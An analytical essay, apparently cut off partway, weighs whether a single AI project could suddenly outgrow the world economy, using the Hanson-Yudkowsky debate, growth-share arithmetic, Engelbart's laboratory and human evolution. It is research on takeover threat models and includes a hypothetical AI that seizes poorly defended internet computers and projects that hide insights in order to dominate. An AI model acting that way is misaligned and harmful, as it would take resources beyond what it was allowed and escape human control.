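# What the economic size of past innovations says about sudden dominance by a single actor

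## The question and how an actor's share of the economy grows

Local takeoff, or "foom", is a hypothetical event in which one initially small project quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. People usually imagine this project as an AI system and the team that runs it. The best-known exchange about the idea is a series of blog posts from late 2008 by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later reissued as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

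Hanson's case relies heavily on history. Farming and industry changed how fast the whole economy grew, but in Hanson's view the first movers, the groups that adopted them before others, gained only a moderate advantage. Yudkowsky answers that at least one small group, the first humans, did take over the world, and that a mind able to improve itself may be too new for the old pattern to apply. The dispute is partly about causes and partly about quantities that one can at least try to estimate: how big the first movers were at the start, how big they became, and how long it took.

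### The claim and two weaker ones

The claim under test is that one actor, starting with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, comes to outweigh everyone else combined within months or a few years. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 blog post, Hanson described the worry as an AI in somebody's basement that grows within weeks until it can take over the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the later debate, Yudkowsky thought the process could take from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

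This claim is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that AI will speed up growth everywhere. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked how likely the world economy is to grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2100. At that rate it would double in a little over two and a half years. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds such growth plausible once AI can broadly substitute for human labor, but concludes that high confidence is unwarranted. Even growth this fast would not change any actor's share of the economy if everyone's output grew by the same 30%.

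Hanson, for example, accepts very fast growth but rejects local takeoff. In the same post where he dismisses the basement AI, he uses the spacing of past transitions to project that the next one could leave the world economy doubling every week to a month. Even someone who believes in an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI in an accelerating loop, can expect the loop to run in many competing projects at once.

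The other weaker claim, which hardly anyone denies, is that some actors will gain more from AI than others. Hanson forecast "only a moderate amount of inequality" between early and late adopters, which leaves room for very rich winners. A company that doubled its share of world output from 0.1% to 0.2% would be spectacularly successful, but 99.8% of the world economy would still lie outside it.

### What to measure

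The main measure of "outweigh" here is economic share, which is an actor's value added divided by gross world product. Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, counting each good once. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organization, calculates the same total by multiplying world population by average income. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* lists it as $118.35 trillion for 2025.

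Value added is what a producer sells minus what it buys from other producers. A bakery that sells $100 of bread made with $60 of flour and electricity has added $40. The miller, the farmer and the power company added the other $60, so adding up the revenues of all four would count the flour several times.

This mistake is common. *Factoid watch* (Quiggin, 2003) discusses the popular claim that 51 of the world's 100 biggest economies are corporations. The claim compares companies' sales with countries' gross domestic product, which is a sum of value added. *Are multinationals really bigger than nations?* (de Grauwe and Camerman, 2003) compared value added for both and found only 37 companies in the top 100. Only two of them, Walmart (44th) and Exxon (48th), were in the top 50. Quiggin was surprised that value added was only about a quarter of sales at big companies such as General Motors.

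Market value is misleading in a different way, because it is a stock of wealth, while gross world product is a yearly flow. It is the price investors would pay today for all the profits they expect a company to make in future. Suppose a company has a market value of $1 trillion, revenue of $200 billion and value added of $50 billion. Those figures equal 0.84%, 0.17% and 0.04% of the World Bank's estimate of gross world product for 2025. Only the last is a share of the economy, and it is a twentieth of the first. It is fairer to compare market value with another stock, such as the world's productive physical capital. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts that capital at roughly $400 trillion, of which $1 trillion is 0.25%.

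Military power can be entirely separate from economic share. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology or in anything else, that is large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The definition does not require a large economy. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the ability to do enormous damage, since the winner might have to withstand every existing and future attack. The entry also treats the advantage as relative to the opposition, so a weapon that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

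Political control can increase suddenly without any economic growth. Forethought considers a small group that seizes the government of the United States, which has about a quarter of world output. The day after the coup, the group would control more production than any company in history. Conversely, a company could in principle produce more than half of the world's output and still be subject to courts, regulators and an army that it does not control.

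A historical case may count as a takeover by one measure and as a minor change by another. Economic share is useful because we can at least estimate it for both a Victorian-era country and a software company, and because it follows simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of a growing share

Let A be the actor's value added in a given year and R the value added of everyone else. The actor's share is

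s = A / (A + R)

and dividing s by the share left to the others gives

s / (1 − s) = A / R.

This ratio is handier than the share itself. It equals 1 at exactly the point where the actor matches the rest of the world, and growth simply multiplies it. Suppose that over a year the actor's output grows by a factor a (1.5 would mean a rise of 50%) and everyone else's by a factor r. The new ratio is aA / rR, which is the old ratio times a/r. After n years at the same pace,

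s(n) / (1 − s(n)) = [s(0) / (1 − s(0))] × (a/r)^n.

The actor's own growth therefore matters only relative to the growth of the rest. Forethought gives the example of the American economy, which it takes to be eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same steady rate, the American economy is still eight times as large a century later. Even a tenfold boom leaves shares unchanged if everyone's output grows tenfold. An actor can also gain share by shrinking what others produce, which makes r less than 1. Stealing productive assets raises the actor's output and lowers that of others at the same time.

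A project that produces $10 billion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion has a 0.01% share, or a ratio to the rest of 1 to 9,999. To reach half of the world economy, it must multiply that ratio by 9,999, which takes about 13.3 doublings relative to everyone else. To do this in one year, it must double relative to the rest every 27 days. To do it in ten years, its growth factor must be 2.5 times that of the rest each year. The table adds two other deadlines, and its last column assumes that everyone else grows 3% a year, close to the 3.1% that the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects for 2026.

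| Time taken to reach half | Actor's yearly growth factor divided by that of the rest | One relative doubling every | Actor's own yearly growth if the rest grows 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9,999 | 27 days | about 10,300-fold |
| 3 years | 21.5 | 82 days | about 22-fold |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 9 months | about 2.6-fold |
| 50 years | 1.2 | 3.8 years | about 1.24-fold |

The starting figures can be quite wrong without changing the number of doublings much. With the World Bank's $118.35 trillion in place of the round $100 trillion, the project needs 13.5 doublings. The IMF also values world output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. That gives $210.3 trillion for 2025, and a project in the United States would then need 14.4 doublings. A project that starts ten times as large needs only 3.3 fewer doublings. This makes rough historical data, including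 any from before the twentieth century, less of a problem.

Already being large helps a great deal more. A country with a quarter of world output has a ratio of 1 to 3 with the rest of the world, so it needs to grow threefold relative to the others, or about 1.6 doublings, to match them. Whether the United States could outgrow the rest of the world is a serious question, but an actor starting in a basement would need almost twelve more doublings than the United States.

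The formula also implies that a small share is weak evidence against a takeoff in progress. Measured in doublings, a share of 1% is halfway from 0.01% to 50%. In the one-year case, the actor would stay under 1% for the first six months and would hold about 11% with 82 days to go. The outcome depends on how fast the ratio grows and how long it keeps growing. Many young companies have more than doubled in a year, but thirteen doublings in a row would be much harder, especially while others watch and copy. Hanson thought in 2008 that bursts in which tools improve one another usually run out quickly. The opposing view requires the burst to last, and some versions of it rely on superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises over time.

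### The outside view and the inference from history

A household can estimate how long its new kitchen will take by listing the jobs and adding up the time for each. This is an inside view, a forecast built from the details of the case at hand. The household could instead take an outside view, a forecast from the statistics of similar past cases, by asking how long its neighbors' kitchens took. The cases chosen as similar, here the neighbors' kitchens, are called the reference class. Hanson takes the distinction between inside and outside views from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. He argues that people rely too much on inside views because they forget how quickly errors add up when they reason about details.

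Applied to AI, the argument from history runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI belongs in a class with the past innovations that most changed the economy, such as farming, industry and computing.
2. For each of these one can identify a first mover and estimate its share of the world before and after.
3. No first mover that began tiny came close to outweighing everyone else within a few years.
4. There were general reasons for this. Progress came in many small pieces, other people copied it, and the leaders depended on what others produced.
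5. The same reasons will hold for AI.
6. Therefore a local takeoff by one AI project is very unlikely.

Hanson has long held a similar view. In the March 2023 podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discussed why the history of the world should give foom "a very low prior", meaning its probability before one looks at the details. On this argument, firms are already superintelligences of a kind, and they improve slowly.

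Most of the support for step 4 concerns lumpiness, or how far total progress comes from a few large innovations instead of many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson points to research on innovation in which most of the gain comes from many small improvements and an occasional larger one. He also points to citation counts, which are not lumpy in any academic field. Citations are a fairly distant proxy for what a discovery lets its owner do. *Outside View of Singularity* gives separate reasons why first movers seem to have gained less with each new growth mode (a long period with a roughly steady growth rate, such as foraging, farming or industry). Information sharing lets an insight spread without its holders having to displace everyone else, and trade lets a leading region's partners grow with it. Hanson also suggests that fewer generations now fit into each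 doubling of the economy, so a head start has less time to compound, but he concedes that this reason depends on generation times, which could change. They would presumably be much shorter for software that copies itself in minutes.

Yudkowsky objected to step 5 in the 2008 debate, writing that the outside view works well on causally similar problems where people are prone to optimism and unforeseen trouble is common, such as kitchen renovations. Yudkowsky argued that it fails when the underlying causes have changed, and that the best one can then do is reason about those causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions. Hanson did not claim that the pattern was a law, and put the probability that the historical series of growth modes would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

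Step 1 has its own problem, called reference class tennis, in which people with enough comparisons can reach any answer, even though each comparison has some merit. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example. One side says AI takeoff will be slow because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will be fast because it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimps to humans. The first side then argues for slow takeoff by comparing AI to the invention of the computer, and the second argues for fast takeoff by comparing it to the invention of the nuclear bomb.

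Hanson's list of great transitions also has only four entries (animal brains, humans, farming and industry), and Yudkowsky cites one of them as a takeover. Even if all four counted for Hanson, they would be too few to support a probability below 1%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, estimates the chance of an outcome that has not occurred in n cases as 1/(n + 2), which is about 17% for four cases. Getting under 1% takes more than 98 cases. Counting every company and laboratory that ever had a promising invention would supply that many, but most of those inventions were nothing like a machine that does research, and the larger the class grows, the less its members have in common with AI. A figure as low as Hanson's therefore has to depend largely on steps 4 and 5, the reasons why leaders stayed small and the expectation that those reasons will last.

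## Engelbart's laboratory and the imaginary company UberTool

The thought experiment that opened the debate of November 2008 shows most clearly why Hanson expected leaders to stay small. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. A lathe can cut parts for a better lathe, and programmers use software to write software. Aid can also run in a loop, from A to B to C and back to A. If the loop is short and the aid is strong, all the tools in it may improve together very quickly. Hanson called such an episode a storm of mutual improvement. By his count, at most three storms in history have been large and lasting enough to change how fast the world economy grows.

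In the business plan that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, the imaginary company UberTool has chosen a set of tools that aid one another and will spend millions of dollars improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries.

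An investor needs very little confidence when the prize is this large. A $10 million investment would break even, on average, with a one in ten million chance of winning a single year's gross world product of $100 trillion. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade a venture capitalist that UberTool had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the innovation would have to be in the same class as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would probably not act that way.

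### The laboratory in Menlo Park

The next day Hanson offered the closest real match to UberTool that he knew. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California, is best known for inventing the computer mouse, but the mouse was a by-product of a much larger plan. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report to the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) argued that a lack of intelligence was probably not what limited people's intellectual work. He thought dozens of disciplines could improve the tools and methods that people think with, and that any one improvement would probably set off a chain of others. This argument came 46 years before UberTool's pitch and closely resembles it.

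Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, describe how Engelbart tried to carry the plan out. He called his method bootstrapping. The staff built a tool, tried it on their own work and refined it so that it would help them build the next one. Military agencies funded this work with growing sums after 1963. On 9 December 1968, Engelbart showed the results, including a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, in a session later called "the mother of all demos". Charles Irby, who later worked for Engelbart, recalled that people were "spellbound". By 1969 the team had grown to some 30 people, who could write, edit, schedule and run programs in their own On-Line System.

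Hanson thought Engelbart's group could hardly have had better conditions. Engelbart had seen very early that computer tools could be used to improve one another, knew in some detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. If a head start on a new kind of tool could let a small group displace the rest of the economy, this group should have had a decent chance, but it "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". According to Hanson, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The whole plan depended on the tools making the team radically better at improving its tools, and they did not seem to do even that.

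The history broadly supports Hanson's account, though the decline was slower and had more causes than his summary suggests. Several of the people who had built the On-Line System left in 1970 and 1971 for the new Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, which became a leader in personal computing. Engelbart had meanwhile volunteered to run the information center of the ARPANET, the military research network that preceded the internet. He hoped the network's users would be the next group to use his system and help develop it, but most of them just wanted a library. Other researchers already had simpler mail programs, so the laboratory's mail system never caught on outside.

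In 1972, Engelbart made the whole staff attend weekly discussion groups on personal and organizational development. One group brought in a self-help course called Erhard Seminars Training, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee for anyone who wanted to take it. The laboratory then fell into an internal crisis. Its reputation had already suffered. In a memo from early 1972, staff member Richard Watson recalled that the laboratory had been "somewhat of a joke" at an earlier meeting of network researchers. Engelbart still ran it until the late 1970s.

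Hanson would predict some of this. Engelbart's people carried what they knew to a competitor, and a system that a few programmers had built around their own habits did not suit other users very well. But a laboratory can also fail because its leader is hard to work with, and such a failure is weak evidence about how far tools can improve one another. Engelbart also did not try the secretive half of UberTool's plan, since he showed his best work to a thousand potential rivals.

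Hanson doubted that traveling in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small insights usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. Hanson allowed that small teams have sometimes acquired sudden power, but he could not recall one that got it from tools that rapidly improved one another. He asked why a small team of AIs should be different.

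### A loop that was too weak

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to take over the world, but gave a different reason. He argued that Engelbart could speed up only the visible part of thinking. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%. The hard part is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in brain processes that cut and paste does not affect. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A programmer can run the compiler on its own code and perhaps make it 50% faster, but only once, since a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements.

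How far such a chain goes depends on a number that Yudkowsky called k, by analogy with a nuclear reactor. If each gain leads to a further gain k times as large, a first gain g adds up in the end to

g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With k at 0.2, the whole chain is worth only 1.25 times its first step, however long it runs. With k at 1 or more, the sum has no limit and growth continues until something else runs out. Yudkowsky's own illustration was a 50% boost in productivity that leads to another 10% and then another 1%. Compounded, these come to about 67%, which is no match for an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

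Dependence on outsiders weakens the loop further. If a laboratory produces only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from chipmakers and other researchers, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its total progress by only 0.5%. Whether the laboratory keeps its better tools to itself or sells them to everyone, it will not get far ahead. Fast growth does not reliably attract outside money either. Yudkowsky's example was Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway had long grown faster than the economy, but still mostly by compounding its own returns. Yudkowsky wrote that the situation would be different if UberTool were itself a mind and could automate more and more of the intellectual labor that the outside world performs.

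Hanson thought this understated what computers had already done. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *recursion magic*, he asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better tools. He also asked why only changes to the architecture of the mind should count as "recursive", when many other innovations have let people deliberately improve new things. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50% gain would matter for foom only if it led to more gains.

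Hanson and Yudkowsky would both have bet against Engelbart, and both of their explanations fit the facts, so his failure is not evidence for one over the other. They disagree about what happens once software does the engineers' work. Hanson expects that progress will still need thousands of small insights from many places, while Yudkowsky expects k to rise above 1. Engelbart's laboratory could not test this, because people had to come up with all of its ideas.

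### What makes a winner's margin large

In the same week, Hanson tried to say more generally when a winner gets far ahead. He imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of some product, such as a lawnmower or a cell phone, and listed 15 factors that affect how much better the best version is than the others.

Lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, is the factor closest to the argument about Engelbart. Luck or talent can then put one firm far ahead, whereas over thousands of small choices the good and the bad tend to average out. Suppose 100 firms each make 10,000 independent choices, with an even chance of getting each one right. The average firm gets 5,000 right and the best about 5,125, a lead of 2.5%. If quality depends on only four such choices, the average firm gets two right and the best gets all four, so it is twice as good. But about six of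 the 100 firms would get all four right, so for one firm to lead alone, the crucial choices must also be hard to get right.

Information leaks reduce the winner's lead because rivals copy the best design, and shared standards make copying easier. Hanson later gave the example of Silicon Valley, where a software company accepts that employees will leave and take secrets with them, because other companies' secrets also leak to it. Interdependence also narrows the gap, since a firm that buys parts from others shares its gains with them and cannot expand much unless they do too. Leaks and interdependence both raise everyone else's growth along with the leader's, so the leader's share of the economy changes slowly. Cumulative advantage widens the gap. If each win brings resources that help with the next one, small early differences can become large.

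Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and suggested additions. One was recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input or changes its design. An AI project's product might do the work of the project's own engineers, whereas a better lawnmower does little for the engineers who designed it. Yudkowsky also expected wider gaps between competitors that differ greatly in structure. He thought competitors would share less if they had different values and saw themselves as racing for a single great prize, which gave AI projects a reason for secrecy that Engelbart never had. He added that some resources are exclusive, unlike a good design, which many people can use at once. An AI that seized all the poorly defended computers on the internet could defend them against other AIs.

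Yudkowsky put most weight on structure, recursivity and cumulative advantage, which he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. The list can't settle this because it gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Readers can infer a narrow margin from it if they think leaks are fast and recursion is weak, or a takeover if they think the reverse.

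### The odds in 2008 and the debate of 2011

Two days after the list, Hanson put the chance of a local takeoff below 1%, compared with Yudkowsky's estimate of above 10%. Both estimates cover only hand-programmed AI. Hanson thought whole-brain emulation, which involves scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer, would probably come first, in about two to six decades. A little of the gap between the estimates may therefore reflect different guesses about which technology would arrive first. Even a chance of nearly 1% would be enormous by the standards of UberTool's investor, and Hanson later said somebody should be working on the danger.

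On 29 June 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions had, and Hanson opposed it. The motion is a weaker claim than local takeoff, because a first mover that ended up with a fifth of the world economy might well satisfy it while others held the rest.

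The audience vote at the debate is close to worthless as evidence about AI. Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against; afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Support fell only slightly, from 53% to 49% of those who voted. A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the margin had moved by six votes while 20 voters had dropped out. The moderator thought that many people had become undecided. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his account of the event, Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

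Yudkowsky held that intelligence rests on a fairly small number of deep insights, and guessed that researchers needed about ten more. Much of his evidence came from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines separated only about five million years ago, which left little time for new mental machinery to evolve, and their brains have almost the same areas. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human, and no chimpanzee raised among people has become a scientist. He also cited the general factor in IQ tests, the many known errors in human reasoning, and the faster progress in very different fields after the invention of science.

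He then added the advantages of running on a computer. At a million times human speed, a year of thought takes about 31 seconds. An AI could also experiment on its own mental processes, copy the ones that worked, and download much of what people already know from the internet.

Hanson replied that a mind is more like a city. New York is a great city because of thousands of particular things in it, and a better-planned city in the desert would not attract many people. On this view, a mind's power comes mostly from its content, which takes a large community a long time to build up. He attributed the human lead over chimpanzees to culture, which gives only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. He added that chimpanzees are no use even in simple jobs because people have never managed to domesticate them.

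Hanson did not see the speed of silicon as a reason to expect one AI team to dominate, since every competing team would have it. This is probably his best point. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person raises its owner's share of the economy only if other people's machines are slower.

There was little evidence from AI itself in 2011. The nearest thing to an experiment was Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It improved for a while and then slowed down, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. He then built Cyc, which had a very large store of knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had not taken off either, though on Lenat's theory it should have. Hanson answered that Cyc might need still more knowledge, or knowledge in another form. That may be true, but without a figure for how much knowledge is enough, no failure by Cyc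 could count as evidence against his explanation.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said that an organization willing to pay for secrecy can have it, and cited the US National Security Agency. Hanson thought that most firms fail to keep secrets, and that a team with thirty insights that others lack will usually lack thirty that others have. Even a large lead can take a long time to drive out competitors. Yudkowsky himself recalled a study, which he thought was by McKinsey, in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the less productive ones still took ten years to go out of business.

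Hanson conceded that brain emulation could produce something much closer to what Yudkowsky feared. An almost correct emulation is useless, but a correct one works as well as a person, and its owner can copy it. If computing is already cheap when one team solves the last problem, that team suddenly has a huge and very fast workforce that nobody else has. Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive at that point, but the example shows that a sharp threshold, with little value just below it and a great deal just above, would change his mind. A commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that ordinary AI might also have such a threshold, between chimpanzee-level and human-level programs.

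Both men accepted that a faster improvement is more likely to stay local if everything else continues at its usual pace. Hanson insisted on that condition because a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. Another commenter objected that Hanson's arguments do not cover nation-states, which start with a large share of the world's research and keep secrets better. That seems right, but the rise of a country that begins with a quarter of world output would not be foom, which starts with a small project.

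### One project against the world

Hanson put his objection most simply in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described a project whose AI reaches a crossover point, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. The system then catches up with the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Bostrom thought this was more likely to take minutes to years than decades, and that one project would probably end up in charge unless there was extensive collaboration beforehand.

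Hanson asked how a single project could innovate so much faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can. Better software makes it easier to write software, both inside and outside the project. A system that can innovate across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules, and Hanson thought that improving so many was far beyond a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets. He compared the idea to a medieval blacksmith building an entire industry alone. If the project keeps its improvements to itself, others cannot build on them, but it also gives up revenue that would help it grow.

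As a rough calculation, suppose the project accounts for a fraction f of the world's research effort and is p times as productive per unit of effort as everyone else. Suppose also that it publishes nothing, while the others publish everything. Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would release theirs. The project can use the others' results as well as its own, so it learns about 1 + fp times as fast as they do. With 0.01% of the effort and ordinary productivity, it would learn about 0.01% faster. To learn twice as fast, it would have to be 10,000 times as productive per unit of effort.

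The point about revenue is weaker. Yudkowsky had noted in 2008 that a company can sell services or products and keep the tools behind them secret, as every firm that does not sell its source code already does. UberTool could therefore earn money without handing its improvements to competitors. It would still share some of its gains with customers and suppliers, and rivals would learn from its products what was possible, but it could grow quickly anyway if p were large enough. Hanson knew of no team whose tools had given it a p anywhere near that large. Yudkowsky's main example of a comparable advantage was a biological one, the first humans.

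## The first humans and the first farmers

Hanson also counts the rise of humans as a great transition, but puts it near the start of a series in which each new leader gained less than the one before. The series comes from a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fits two million years of world output with three growth modes. Nobody recorded output for most of that period, but people lived so close to subsistence that population is a fair guide to output.

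| Growth mode | When it came to dominate | Doubling time | Growth during the mode | Human generations (25 years) per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 480-fold | about 9,000 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 190-fold | 36 |
| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 590-fold | 0.25 |

When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. The date for industry looks odd because the model phases industry in very slowly. The model combines the output of an old mode, x, and a new one, y, as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A higher value makes the switch abrupt, as if the modes compete, and a value near zero makes it gradual, as if they complement each other. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for farming, which makes sense because farmers and foragers wanted the same land, and at 0.094 for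 industry.

The foraging row has the weakest support. Hanson used only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he called the data on foraging and early farming "pretty poor". AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a rival model in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, rather than in steps. If that model is closer to the truth, it is hard to say when a mode began or who started it.

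A new mode grows from a tiny part of the economy to most of it, but the people who started it may or may not share in the gains. In *History of Transition Inequality*, a June 2008 blog post, Hanson measured how well these people did by their descendants. A few thousand early humans are the ancestors of nearly everyone alive. Farming populations, by contrast, contributed only 20 to 50% of the later population in the places Hanson looked at, and Western Europeans gained even less from starting industry.

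### Why later leaders might gain less

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson attributed the decline to fewer generations per doubling of the economy, better sharing of information and wider interdependence. As a rough illustration of the first reason, suppose first movers raise 0.1% more surviving children per generation than everyone else throughout one doubling. Their ratio to the rest of the population grows about 8,000-fold over the 9,000 generations of a forager doubling, but less than 4% over the 36 generations of a farming doubling. If a program can copy itself in an hour and the economy doubles in a week, however, one doubling contains 168 generations, so the number of generations would favor first movers more than it did under farming.

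Hanson thought the trends toward more sharing and more interdependence were fairly robust. A forager can learn to plant wheat by watching a neighbor. A band of foragers loses little when a nearby band disappears, but a town hurts itself if it ruins its suppliers and customers.

### A few thousand ancestors

The human case looks much like a takeover by a tiny group. Hanson wrote that human ancestors went through several bottlenecks of at most a few thousand individuals, and that later waves of migrants from Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. Neanderthals and other archaic humans survive only as a small fraction of living people's DNA.

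Modern humans spread out of Africa roughly 60,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. This takeover was fast for its time, because 20,000 years is only about 9% of the time the forager economy took to double. With today's economy growing 3% a year, 9% of the doubling time is about two years. If speed should be measured in doublings, as Hanson's projections assume, this precedent favors Yudkowsky.

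It is less clear that a new ability caused the whole takeover. A drought or an epidemic can also reduce a population to a few thousand people, who then become everyone's ancestors because they survived. The dates also do not fit very well, since Hanson's foraging mode began about two million years ago, long before the migration that displaced the Neanderthals. Hanson admitted that nobody knows the size of the first group with the key change in the brain.

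Yudkowsky used the human case mainly as a precedent for a jump in capability. His November 2008 blog post *Surprised by Brains* is a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligent being. The skeptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without building anything complicated, and expects chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genes with early humans, to be 95% as good at trading ideas. These sound like sensible outside views, but they turn out to be completely wrong. In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that this was only a surface analogy, meant to stop people from dismissing a forecast because it sounds absurd.

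In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that the cause was a cascade, in which each improvement makes the next one easier to reach. He suggested that modeling other minds led to self-modeling, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded cleverness even more. Natural selection did not have to speed up for this to happen. He admitted that he was guessing at the order and had a sample of one.

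The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting for technology. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argued that a chimpanzee's daily problems have little to do with making tools, doing science or building up culture. Simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for a very long time. AI developers pursue useful abilities directly, so they should find such changes early and make fairly smooth progress. Christiano conceded that if evolution had been selecting mainly for technology, the human case would count against smooth progress, because it would suggest that a few times more computing power and a little tuning can radically expand a system's power.

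In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo was only 50% confident that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. One reason for doubt is that culture may be nearly useless until animals copy one another accurately. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability p, a chain of learners lasts for 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%, so a small gain in accuracy can make culture much more valuable. A commenter objected that some skills are much harder to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can pass on might still rise gradually.

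Ngo gave only 30% to the other claim in Christiano's reply, that developers will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. Developers may look in the wrong direction for years while computers get cheaper, so a late insight could have a large effect at once. If the two claims are independent, Ngo's figures imply a 15% chance that Christiano's reply is right. Ngo still moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, because he was unsure that the two claims captured the real disagreement. Christiano gives a plausible cause of the human jump that need not apply to AI. But nobody knows how smooth the path would have been if evolution had selected for technology, so the precedent is still some evidence for a fast takeoff.

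In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that part of the human takeoff came from a sharp cultural shift that would not happen when people train AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages of its own. Nobody can join a thousand brains into a larger one, but a developer may be able to just run more AI.

Who benefits from a jump in capability depends partly on how easily innovations spread, as Hanson argued in the comments on *Surprised by Brains*. Genes hardly cross from one species to another, so the early human innovations could spread only as humans did. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation, which limits what the first group gains. He asked what barriers would stop future innovations from spreading too. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs did trade improvements among themselves, which he thought unlikely, a human could not simply install a better cortical algorithm.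 Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the other AIs.

Both may be right. The barrier between an AI and a human brain is about as high as the one between species, but the barrier between two AI projects is much lower, since they hire from the same pool of engineers and use similar hardware. The human precedent is therefore a better fit for a world in which AIs together outgrow people than for one in which a single project outgrows all the others.

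### Farmers and foragers in ancient DNA

Hanson's figure of 20 to 50% for farming covered Europe, Africa and Bali, and he concluded that locals "learned to adapt invader techniques fast enough to survive". He wrote before anyone had sequenced a complete ancient human genome. Geneticists can now compare the people who lived in a place before and after farming arrived, and these comparisons show that his figure is far too low for much of Europe.

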